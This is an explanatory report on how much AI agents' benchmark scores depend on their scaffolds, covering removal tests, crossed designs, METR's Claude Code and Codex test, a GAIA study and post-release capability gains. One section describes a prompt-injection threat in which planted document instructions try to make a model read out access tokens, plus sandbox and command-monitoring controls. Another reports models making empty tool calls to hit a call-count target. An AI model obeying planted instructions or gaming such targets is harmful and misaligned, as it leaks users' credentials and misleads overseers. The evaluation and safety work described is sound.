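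To separate the value of a part's function from the value of the model's familiarity with it, a tester can add a third condition that replaces the part with an unfamiliar version that does the same job. *LOCA-bench* happens to include this comparison. Opus 4.5 gained 6.0 points with the team's own version of code-based tool calling, and 9.3 points more than that with Anthropic's version. If the two versions were equally good software, the 6.0 points would measure the value of the function and the 9.3 points the value of familiarity. The value of the function should change with the model's ability, while the value of familiarity depends on which scaffold the developer uses to train its next models.

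Parts can also depend on one another. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a scaffold built for a small model raised its score on security tasks by 36.1 points. Restoring the original instructions lowered the score by 35.5 points, and removing the three added tools lowered it by 30.4. These losses add up to far more than the whole gain, so the instructions and tools evidently depended on each other. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) found a similar pair in a ledger of the agent's work and a file of lessons from earlier runs. The ledger alone did not measurably improve a 9-billion-parameter model, but the two together did. Removing one part at a time would therefore count the same gain twice, and adding the ledger to a bare scaffold would miss its value. Rajasekaran first tried removing many parts at once, but the scaffold got worse and he could not tell which parts had mattered. The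 practical compromise is to remove parts one at a time and then test any pair that seems connected.

Easy tasks can make any part look temporary. If a model scores 97% without the checklist, the checklist can add at most 3 points. Rajasekaran's evaluator was unnecessary for work the model could do on its own but useful for work at the limit of its ability. The tester should therefore add harder tasks as models improve and report the part's value at each level of difficulty.

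### Access, permissions and records

The removal test suits parts that make up for a model's weakness. Other parts do jobs that intelligence can't do, so a stronger model still needs them. In the repair job, the message that urges a stalled agent to continue is temporary, because more capable models should need it less. But no model can run the tests without a shell or some other tool for acting on the project. Logins, network connections and the programs that carry out tool calls also provide access, though particular forms of access come and go, as the results for typed tools show.

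Permissions may matter more as models improve. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out that a sandbox is a stronger control than an instruction in the prompt because it does not depend on the model's cooperation. Anthropic reports that its hosted agents once ran model-written code in the same container as the passwords and access tokens for outside services, so an attacker who planted instructions in a document could try to get the model to read those tokens out. Limiting what each token could do would have helped, but that approach relies on the model being unable to do much with a limited token, which becomes less safe to assume with every release. The engineers instead moved the tokens to where code in the sandbox cannot reach them.

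A removal test would usually lead developers to delete a permission restriction. Blocking an expenses portal's internal address, for example, would lower the agent's score or leave it unchanged, but the reason for blocking it has nothing to do with the score. The way permissions are enforced can still change. Anthropic has tried having a second copy of Claude read each shell command and judge whether it is safe, which reduces the need for separate restricted tools. Anthropic recommends this only for tasks where the user trusts the general direction of the work.

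Records are also a lasting part of the scaffold, for a similar reason. Anthropic's hosted service keeps a log of every event outside both the model and the program that runs the loop, so a new process can pick up the job after a crash. Even a better model has no access to a crashed process's history unless that history was saved. People also need the log to find out what an agent did. Notes that only remind the model are harder to classify, because a longer context window or better recall could replace them.

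Context management fits neither group well. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* lists it among the parts that do not obviously depend on the model's strength, yet the resets became useless within months. Fan and colleagues found that its value depended heavily on the size of the context window. On SWE-bench, shortening the transcript added an average of 35.7 points with a 32,000-token limit and 2.7 points with a 128,000-token limit. With the smaller window, their fullest method raised the 30B model's score from 9.4% to 21.2% and the 550B model's from 6.4% to 55.6%. The stronger model gained far more because it had been running out of context on many tasks it could otherwise solve.

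Context resets and transcript shortening are both forms of context management, but they need separate forecasts. The resets addressed a habit of one model that has since gone away. Shortening addresses a mismatch between the length of the task and the size of the context window, so its future depends on which grows faster. Editing tools also need more than one forecast, because they can correct a weak model's mistakes, match the format it learned in training, and stop it from overwriting a file that someone else has changed. Only the first of these jobs should shrink reliably as models improve. Amazon Science's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* suggests looking for features that survive a change of model, such as refusing an ambiguous edit and showing the model exactly which lines changed. By contrast, it reports that an instruction to make 50 or more tool calls was useful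 with Claude, while Gemini and Grok treated the number as a target and made empty calls to reach it.

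## Measuring how much a score depends on the scaffold

The removal test takes one part out of a scaffold. To measure how much a score depends on the whole scaffold, an evaluator has to swap the entire program and do so with several models, because a scaffold that helps one model can hold back another.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every model runs in every scaffold on the same tasks. The score of model *m* in scaffold *e* then splits into four parts:

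s(m, e) = μ + αₘ + βₑ + γₘₑ

Here μ is the average of all the scores, αₘ is the model's average minus μ, and βₑ is the scaffold's average minus μ. The remainder, γₘₑ, is the interaction. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a comparison of ten models in seven scaffolds, computes it in the usual way, by subtracting the model's average and the scaffold's average from the score, then adding back μ. A positive interaction means the model does better in that scaffold than expected from the two averages.

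Starace's results on GAIA are a good worked example. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The table compares two scaffolds with identical tools on the harder of the two levels he tested, with 86 questions and three attempts at each. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model plans, acts and reviews its answer in a loop. In the planner-executor scaffold, it writes a plan without using tools and then follows the plan from a fresh prompt. The last two columns are in percentage points.

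| Model | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Model's effect | Interaction with planner-actor-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.7% | 24.5% | −33.2 | +11.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.4% | 71.0% | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.7% | 82.4% | +12.3 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.2% | 86.0% | +9.8 | −7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.9% | 82.2% | +9.3 | −3.7 |
| Average | 72.4% | 69.2% | | |

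The two scaffolds differ by only 3 points on average, which makes the choice look unimportant. But Haiku scores 26 points lower with the planner-executor and Gemini scores 11 points higher, and these changes mostly cancel in the average. Opus leads in one scaffold and Gemini in the other. (That reversal is fragile. The scores leave out attempts that ended in a particular software fault, which affected only the Anthropic models. If those attempts count as failures, Gemini scores higher than Opus in both scaffolds, and GPT-5.5 takes the lead with the planner-actor-rater.)

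Researchers often condense such a table into shares of variance. Here the model accounts for 87% of the variation among the ten scores, the scaffold for 1% and the interaction for 12%. Without Haiku, the shares become 62%, 7% and 31%, though the other scores are unchanged. Including a very weak model widens the range of ability, which makes the scaffold look less important. A share like 87% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the models differ in ability.

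The scaffold's share of the variance also depends on which total it is measured against. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the model explains 2.7% of the variance in whether each single attempt succeeded and the scaffold explains 0.3%, but most of that variance comes from the tasks and from chance. *MedicalHarness* (2026) ran five models on 107 medical tasks and attributes 58% of the variance to the model, 12% to the scaffold, 12% to the interaction between them and 18% to differences between repeated runs. The two sets of figures are compatible, but they can't go in one ranking of how much scaffolds matter.

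### Public leaderboards are mostly not crossed

Leaderboard scores are easy to collect, but they may not be enough to separate a model's effect from its scaffold's. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified and found that 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. If only one team has run a model, in a scaffold that no other team used, no statistical method can separate the two effects.

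Across all 166 runs, Bulut's analysis attributes 53% of the variance in ability to the model and 38% to the scaffold. He then kept only a subset of 35 runs in which every model was tested with at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. In that subset, the model accounted for 81% of the variance, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. The scaffold's share is still uncertain, with an interval from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model accounted for 88%, the scaffold for 8% and the pairing for 4%.

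An interaction between model and scaffold that is small on average can still be large for particular pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result among the overlapping runs, 53%, in a scaffold from the company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored 26% in that scaffold and 38% to 39% in two others. Bulut also tried to predict the scores of runs that paired a known model with a known scaffold for the first time. The predictions were off by 7.4 points on average, while averaging the same model's other runs was off by 7.2, so knowing the scaffold did not help.

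### How many runs a comparison needs

Scores also vary between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs without changes. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating a run in the same scaffold.

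No scaffold led consistently across the models. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, passed 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. But the scaffold had a real effect with some models. With Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set of 445 tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds, apparently because it does not continue a response that reaches the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent.

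The number of tasks needed follows from the standard error given earlier for the removal test. Let *d* again be the share of tasks on which only one of the two succeeds, and Δ the true difference between their scores. To detect Δ four times in five at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs roughly

n ≈ 7.8 × d / Δ²

tasks. With *d* at 13%, a 12-point difference takes about 70 tasks, a 5-point difference about 400, and a 3-point difference over 1,100. This agrees with Liu and Han's own figures. They would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time with 45 tasks, and a difference of about 5 points four times in five with 445. Testing whether two models respond differently to a scaffold swap takes about twice as many tasks for an effect of the same size, because the noise in both models' differences adds up.

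The total number of runs is the product of the numbers of models, scaffolds, tasks and attempts per task. Starace's design of five models, three scaffolds, 139 questions and three attempts came to 6,255 runs.

Extra tasks can't replace extra scaffolds if the aim is to rank models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, borrow a method from educational testing to show why. Let σ²ₘ be the variance of the models' underlying abilities, σ²ₘₑ the variance of the interaction, and *k* the number of scaffolds. With infinitely many tasks, the reliability of the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches only

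σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₑ / k)

A scaffold that raises every model's score equally does not change their ranking, so its effect does not appear in this formula. If the interaction variance is half the model variance, testing with one scaffold caps the reliability at 0.67, while testing with three raises the cap to 0.86. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, on nine public benchmarks, unlimited tasks would increase the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

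They also estimated how similarly two scaffolds rank the same models. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce published computations. These estimates are rough because most of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds, and the uncertainty range for Online-Mind2Web extends from almost zero to 0.58.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

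METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. METR takes most of these measurements with the scaffolds ReAct and Triframe, and many people suspected that the leading coding products would do much better. In February 2026 METR published a direct test, in which it ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It had already measured Opus in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

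Codex is a simple loop like ReAct with a more sophisticated file editor. Claude Code can also start sub-agents to search a codebase or plan. Both have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list, and each product's developer has tuned it for the developer's own models. METR added messages telling the agent how many tokens it had left and retries for requests that timed out. It also read transcripts of tasks on which Codex and Claude Code did far worse than its own scaffolds. In some, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs.

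METR compared the scaffolds using the bootstrap, a method that repeatedly draws random samples from the results and recalculates the time horizons for each one. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what we would expect if the scaffolds performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

One possible explanation was that the products needed more tokens. METR plotted each agent's score against tokens used, and the curve for Opus in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off. METR therefore reran Opus in Claude Code with 32 million tokens, four times the original budget, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

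Some behaviours in the transcripts may explain why the products had no advantage. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex addressed a user who did not exist, with offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." In one run, Opus in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the last step, and submitted it anyway. Another task allowed a limited number of queries to a function. In several runs, Opus used most of them in a script that did not print the results, so it got no information from those queries.

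METR notes that its connections to the two products were still rough, and that prompts discouraging the agents from giving up early might have helped moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a coding version of the model, might use Codex better than GPT-5 does, although METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. METR also notes that the products are built mainly for people who check in on the work, while its own agents work alone. Earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had shown no major improvement either, and METR concludes that the difference is probably not huge for other recent models.

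Each model had a different pair of scaffolds, so the design was not crossed. It is also unclear how large a difference the test could have missed. We would expect a result like 50.7% from two equal scaffolds, but if the measurements are noisy, one could still be appreciably better.

An April 2026 critique of METR's methods argued that the time horizon chart understated what agents could do because METR did not test Claude Code or Codex, but withdrew that objection after a reader pointed out that METR had tested them. It also said that the confidence intervals were too wide and that the task set had too few long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take a person under four minutes, so those tasks gave almost no information about its limit.

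A METR researcher replied that the wide intervals come largely from uncertainty about the task set, so differences between models are generally significant even when the intervals overlap. The researcher agreed that the shortage of long tasks was a problem and said METR was working on it. Money alone would not fix it, because long tasks are hard to design and need human experts to time them. The point about intervals also supports METR's scaffold comparison, since agents tested on the same tasks share much of the uncertainty. But the shortage of long tasks weakens the comparison, because only tasks near the edge of a model's ability can separate two good scaffolds, and METR had few of these for strong models.

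### The GAIA study

In June 2026, Starace reported much larger effects. He had registered his hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Besides the two scaffolds in the table above, he tested a ReAct agent. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the planner-actor-rater and 56% with ReAct, a gap of 28 points.

That gap combines the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools, because the ReAct agent had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, and it had no text editor. Opus's scores on the two scaffolds with identical tools differ by about one point.

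The other correction is for the software fault, in which Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own programming library could not read. This spoiled 314 attempts, mostly in the two planning scaffolds. The 28-point gap excludes those attempts, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The fault arose in runs long enough for the scaffold to have dropped earlier web addresses from the context, and these runs may well have involved harder questions than average. If so, excluding them makes the planning scaffolds look better than they are, so the real gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

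Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The table shows the gap, in points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | Harder questions, faults counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
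| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The Anthropic models match the prediction on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. He rejected the prediction, and a statistical test confirmed that scaffold effects differ between models, however he treated the faults. The gap for Opus on easy questions may be narrow only because it scored above 80% in all three scaffolds, which left little room for differences. It is much less certain that Opus depends on the scaffold more than Haiku does, because their order changes with how the faults are treated. These results give no firm basis for expecting the gap to shrink as models improve.

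Small gaps in such a table may be due to chance. The gap is the best score minus the worst, so it can't be negative, and random error alone can make it positive. If three scaffolds were equally good and each score had an independent error of 3 points, the gap would average about 5 points. GPT-5.5's gap of 6 points may also be due to chance, as none of the three pairwise comparisons between its scores is statistically significant.

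### Why the two results can both hold

The most important difference is probably the quality of the weakest scaffold. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so each product had to beat the better of METR's two scaffolds for that model. Starace measured the gap between the best and worst scaffolds, which one poor scaffold is enough to make large. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), ReAct was the worst of four scaffolds for all three models on a test of customer-service agents.

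A scaffold can also score badly just because it is poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which five scaffolds using the same model had scores that spanned 27 points. One of the five scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

The tasks also differ. METR's are mostly self-contained technical work that an agent can do with a shell, which nearly every scaffold provides and developers train for heavily. Many GAIA questions require finding something on the web, so a different search tool can change the result. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on long AI research tasks in Claude Code, OpenCode and each developer's own scaffold. The three models ranked in the same order each time, which looks more like METR's result. In *MedicalHarness*, by contrast, the scaffold and its interaction with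 the model accounted for 40% of the variance in one medical setting.

Tight limits also make the scaffold more important. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave an agent a context window of about 20,000 tokens and compared two configurations of one scaffold. Shortening old tool results and intervening when the work stalled raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169.

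METR's test could have missed a moderate effect because of its sample size, and small studies can easily report large effects by chance. The largest difference in the customer-service comparison, 27 points, came from four tasks out of 15.

Finally, the models ran under different conditions. Starace turned reasoning off for every model to control costs, although his registered plan had it on. A separate planning step may add more when a model can't reason at length before acting, but he did not test this. Opus 4.5 showed no difference in METR's test but does show one elsewhere, so the choice of model isn't the whole explanation. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores of 52.1% and 57.8% for Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds. The lower-scoring scaffold used 65 times as many input tokens.

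For a strong model on coding tasks, replacing one well-maintained scaffold with another will usually move the score by about 5 points or less. Differences of 20 points or more tend to appear when one scaffold lacks a useful tool, handles a small context window badly, or doesn't work properly with the model or the test.

### Scientific tasks

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) varied the model and the scaffold independently in eight scientific domains. Its test software, Corral, gave three models the same tools for tasks ranging from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution. After more than 25,000 runs, the researchers fitted a statistical model to predict which attempts would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and breadth of the task for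 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

They conclude that the model is the main determinant of performance, but they compared widely different models (GPT-4o from 2024, the open model GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in nearly identical scaffolds. One scaffold was ReAct, in which the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text, and the other used the structured tool calls that developers' interfaces provide. They say the two differ in how the model expresses actions. The 1.5% is good evidence that notation mattered little on these tasks, in line with the small median difference in the earlier experiments on tool formats. It doesn't show what better planning, memory or tools would add.

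In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues copied the opening steps of a successful run into a new attempt and let the agent continue. In routine work such as building a machine-learning pipeline, one or two copied steps were enough to beat the usual success rate. Copying helped with identifying ions or molecules and planning chemical syntheses only when it covered nearly the whole run. A scaffold that only improves the agent's first steps would probably do little for those tasks. The experiment doesn't rule out help from a new tool or an independent check, because the copied steps supply neither.

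### The case for one neutral scaffold

Some evaluators use the same scaffold for every model. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 300 office, media and consultation tasks, all in one scaffold that they wrote themselves. The scaffold has no model-specific prompts, retry rules or other code. They avoid products such as Claude Code because a score from one reflects the product's engineering as well as the model, and nobody can reproduce it once the product changes.

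Liu and Han cite a study that found more than two releases a day for popular coding scaffolds. The study also found that, over 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with a fixed model, the score did not improve significantly but token use nearly doubled. Updates may therefore make published costs out of date sooner than published scores.

A scaffold can favour one model even when every model uses it, because that model may have trained on similar tools. Ye and colleagues modelled their scaffold partly on Claude Code, and its tools share names with Claude Code's, such as Bash, Read, Edit and Grep. They give two reasons to think this does not favour Claude. No model family leads on every measure, and the scaffold rejected 1.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's calls as badly formed, compared with 2.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's.

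Neither reason is conclusive. Claude could gain several points from familiar tools and still lose on some measures. The rejection rate covers only the form of a call, so it would not reveal a model that writes valid calls but uses the tools less skilfully. Running a few of the models in a second, quite different scaffold would be a more direct check.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses a more strictly neutral scaffold. Its researchers wrote a minimal one themselves to be certain that none of the tested models had trained in it. They also used a scaffold in which one of the models had trained. Comparing that model's two scores indicates how much it gains from a familiar scaffold, although the scaffolds also differ in their features.

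### Choosing the scaffold for a test

A company that wants to know whether its own agent can do a job should test the agent with the scaffold it will deploy, rather than a neutral one, and record the scaffold's version number.

To support the claim that a model cannot do something with any existing scaffold, evaluators should test several scaffolds, including the developer's own and at least one that supplies every tool the task plausibly needs, and use the best. They should choose the best scaffold on one group of tasks and report its score on another, as *Harness-Bench* does when it selects a scaffold for each model. *Harness-Bench* also keeps tasks with the same grading template in the same group. If evaluators instead choose and score scaffolds on the same tasks, the best of three equally good scaffolds will overstate the true score by about 2.5 points on average when each score has an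 independent error of 3 points. A safety team might accept that error, because it makes the model look more capable than it is, but a company advertising its scaffold should not. The best current score is only a starting point for claims about scaffolds that nobody has written yet.

Evaluators need more than one scaffold to rank models, because even a neutral scaffold may suit some models better than others. They can first test all the models in one neutral scaffold, then retest those with close scores in a second neutral scaffold and in each developer's own. If the order changes, they should report a tie or name the scaffold in which each model leads. For readers choosing between finished products, evaluators should use each developer's own scaffold and present the result as a ranking of products.

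To measure a trend over several years, evaluators should keep one scaffold fixed and also run each new leading model in the best current scaffold. If the difference between the two scores grows from one generation to the next, the fixed scaffold is holding the newer models back and the trend line is too shallow. When evaluators replace the fixed scaffold, they should run several older models in both the old and new scaffolds.

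A team that can run its full test with only one scaffold can run a small crossed pilot with two models, two scaffolds and two runs of each pairing. On 100 tasks this takes 800 attempts, and the repeated runs show how much the scores vary by chance. If outcomes change at the 13% rate that Liu and Han found, a single run of each scaffold would usually reveal a 10-point difference for one model but often miss a 5-point one.

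## Estimating how far an existing model can be improved after release

Testing a model with different scaffolds shows what it can do with current software. After a release, users write new scaffolds, connect the model to new tools and, if they have access to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), train it further. The model's best score can therefore keep rising even if its developer does nothing. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls such changes post-training enhancements and proposes a common unit for comparing them.

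### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test may be worth much more, or much less, than ten on a trivia test. Davidson and colleagues convert both into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model, because models trained with more compute are generally more capable. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score without the enhancement.
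2. Measure its score with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that an unenhanced model of the same kind would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

One of their cases is Toolformer, a model with about 6 billion parameters that Schick and colleagues fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Training the original model took about 1.5 × 10²² operations. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, some 20 times as many, yet Toolformer beat it on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. An unenhanced model would need more compute than GPT-3 to match Toolformer on those tests, so the gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 20. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 0.1% of the original training. Toolformer did not significantly improve on translation, even though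 it had a translation tool, so the gain there was about 1.

Sometimes no larger model has a score close enough for a direct comparison, and the equivalent increase in compute has to be estimated from a fitted line. Lightman and colleagues trained a verifier, a model that rates proposed solutions, on human judgements of every step instead of only the final answer. This added 8 points on a mathematics benchmark. A model with 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

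### Five kinds of enhancement

The survey sorts enhancements into five kinds. The table gives one example of each, with the gain on a benchmark where it helped.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
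| Scaffolding | LATS, which searches through many possible actions | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Solution choice | A verifier picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

"Scaffolding" here means programs that structure the model's reasoning or pass information between copies of the model. Engineers now use "scaffold" more broadly, and a scaffold in their sense can also include new tools, prompts and ways of choosing an answer.

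Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Developing an enhancement typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, so people who could not afford to train a leading model could still improve one. Some of the enhancements that took the least compute to develop took a lot of compute to run, which matters less to someone who needs one success than to a company serving millions of users.

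Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other papers and ran no experiments. They say they have little confidence in any individual estimate but think the estimates are informative in aggregate.

### Why a large gain can mislead

A compute-equivalent gain depends on both how good the enhancement is and how much extra compute would have helped. If 200 times the compute had added only 5 points instead of 20 in the verifier example, the same 8-point improvement would have a gain of 200^(8/5), or about 4,800. This problem appears in the survey, where fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific papers and submitting its most common answer had an estimated gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark and 6 on another. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high. A ranking of enhancements by gain would therefore partly reflect which benchmarks were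 used to measure them.

The estimated gain also depends on which models are compared. The gain of over 9 for step-by-step reasoning comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had trained on too little text for its size, making extra compute look less useful than it was. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the estimate was meaningless. The newer datasets also involved less mathematics, where step-by-step reasoning helps most, so the two sets of estimates don't entirely conflict.

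Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method looks best, which probably inflates the estimated gains further. Forecasters also cannot simply multiply the gains from different enhancements. Two enhancements worth a factor of 20 each would be worth a factor of 400 together only if their benefits did not overlap, and Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns.

For agents, C′ may not exist at all, because a model without tools can't edit a file or browse the web however long it trains. They suggest comparing two scaffolds instead. C′ then becomes the training compute at which a model in the old scaffold would match the present model in the new one. An evaluator could estimate this by running several models of one family in both scaffolds, although a line fitted to three or four models would leave the estimate very uncertain.

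### What developers have since built into training

Developers now apply many of the enhancements covered in the 2023 survey before release. Fine-tuning on human instructions and ratings was already standard then. Users once had to prompt models to reason step by step, but developers now train reasoning models to do this. Developers also train models to use tools, as OpenAI and Anthropic both report. In one surveyed method, a model wrote coding puzzles, solved them, and was trained on the solutions that passed an automatic check. A similar method, reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, has become a standard way to train models for reasoning and agentic tasks, according to *AutoScaffold* (2026). Developers can also use scaffolding during training by adding hints or partial solutions to the model's prompts.

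Other enhancements remain at least partly outside the model. A model can learn to search well, but the search engine and the documents remain separate from it. Sampling many answers and choosing among them still requires a program to run the samples, as Triframe does with its proposed actions. Worked examples in the prompt have become less important for agents, since a scaffold such as Inspect's standard agent can work with just a general instruction.

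Training a model cannot always replace a scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments with nested brackets and with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze. The researchers trained student models to reproduce, without a scaffold, the behaviour of a teacher model that had one. Students the same size as the teacher performed worse than it did, while sufficiently large ones matched and eventually passed it. Longer reasoning could also help close the gap. The tasks are small and artificial, but the results suggest that a later, larger model is more likely than the present one to gain the scaffold's benefit through training.

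A forecaster who applies the survey's gains to a 2026 model would therefore count many improvements twice, because the model's ordinary score already includes them. But reasoning models also gave users a new way to raise scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that users can often pay for more compute on each task.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024 METR published an experiment that measured the effect of the developer's training separately from the effect of other people's work on the scaffold. It used 195 tasks from 12 groups, including programming, repairing servers, answering questions with web access and making rough numerical estimates. With the simplest scaffold, which offered only a shell and Python, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. The version that OpenAI released in June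 2023 succeeded on 30% with the same scaffold.

METR then spent considerable effort on the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's own format for tool calls and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and let a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, choose one. The score rose to 38%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

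The gain from METR's work was not statistically significant, but it could still be large enough to be useful. Each score had a margin of error of 6 points, so if we treat the errors as independent, the gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. This range is only approximate because METR ran both agents on the same tasks.

We can express both improvements as equivalent increases in training compute. METR found that OpenAI's training of GPT-4 added about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's fullest scaffold. Davidson and colleagues use a rough estimate that GPT-4 took ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5. On that basis, the 26 points METR reports for OpenAI's training (25 by the rounded scores) are equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 10, and METR's own 8 points are equivalent to multiplying it by 10^(8/26), or about 2.

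The result suggests that the size of a safety margin, the allowance added to a measured capability for improvements before the next test, should depend heavily on how much training the model has already had. An evaluator who tests a raw model needs a very large margin, because ordinary training could multiply its score. Once a developer has trained the model competently for agentic work, outsiders who can change only the scaffold may struggle to improve it much. But a margin based on METR's 8 points would not cover the gains from another round of training by the developer, or by someone who had stolen the weights.

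The numbers are also biased in several ways. METR selected tasks that it expected these agents to find neither trivial nor impossible, and for some groups of tasks it first checked that a related agent could solve at least one. This selection tends to enlarge the differences between agents. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% may be too low and the estimated benefit of OpenAI's training too high. Other limits may have led it to underestimate how far the agents could be improved. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it left several obvious techniques untried. Few of the tasks tested dangerous abilities, for which developers may have done less training and left more room for improvement. METR expected that substantial room remained.

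In guidelines from the same month, METR proposes a way to check a margin afterwards. Another team tries to improve the model's performance significantly, and evaluators later compare their projections with what agents achieve. This would show whether the margin had been too small for the methods people found, but it can't settle in advance how much effort to improve the model is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make, but acknowledges that further improvement is always possible and that the appropriate amount of effort is an open question.

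Evaluators may have little time to adapt a scaffold to a new model. METR spent four days doing this for o1-preview in September 2024. The resulting agents did no better on METR's general tasks than agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already public, although some of o1-preview's reasoning was impressive. METR judged many of the failures to be spurious and said it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities. However, its broad definition of "spurious" included many problems that a small change to the scaffold would not easily fix. METR therefore had a lower bound on the model's abilities and good reason not to treat it as their limit, but no estimate of how far the score would rise with more work.

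### The dispute over unused capacity

People still disagree about how much undiscovered ability existing models have. *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this ability an overhang and argues that safety policies ignore it. Companies put most of their effort into the next generation of models, so they never fully explore the current one. People discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities only after its release, and in three years they will presumably know much more about today's models. If so, a model may pass a danger threshold before a test shows that it has.

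Several commenters disagreed. One argued that reinforcement learning had already brought out much of the easily reached ability, at least on the kinds of task used in training. Another cited METR's experiment, in which OpenAI's training mattered far more than METR's scaffold, and SWE-bench, where Claude Opus 4 scored 67% with little more than a shell, against 74% in the comparison figure. A third said that current models fail on difficult bugs and unfamiliar code because their thinking is shallow, which better prompts can't fix. That commenter also said that many successful prompts contain human work on the specific task, so the improved score overstates the AI's contribution.

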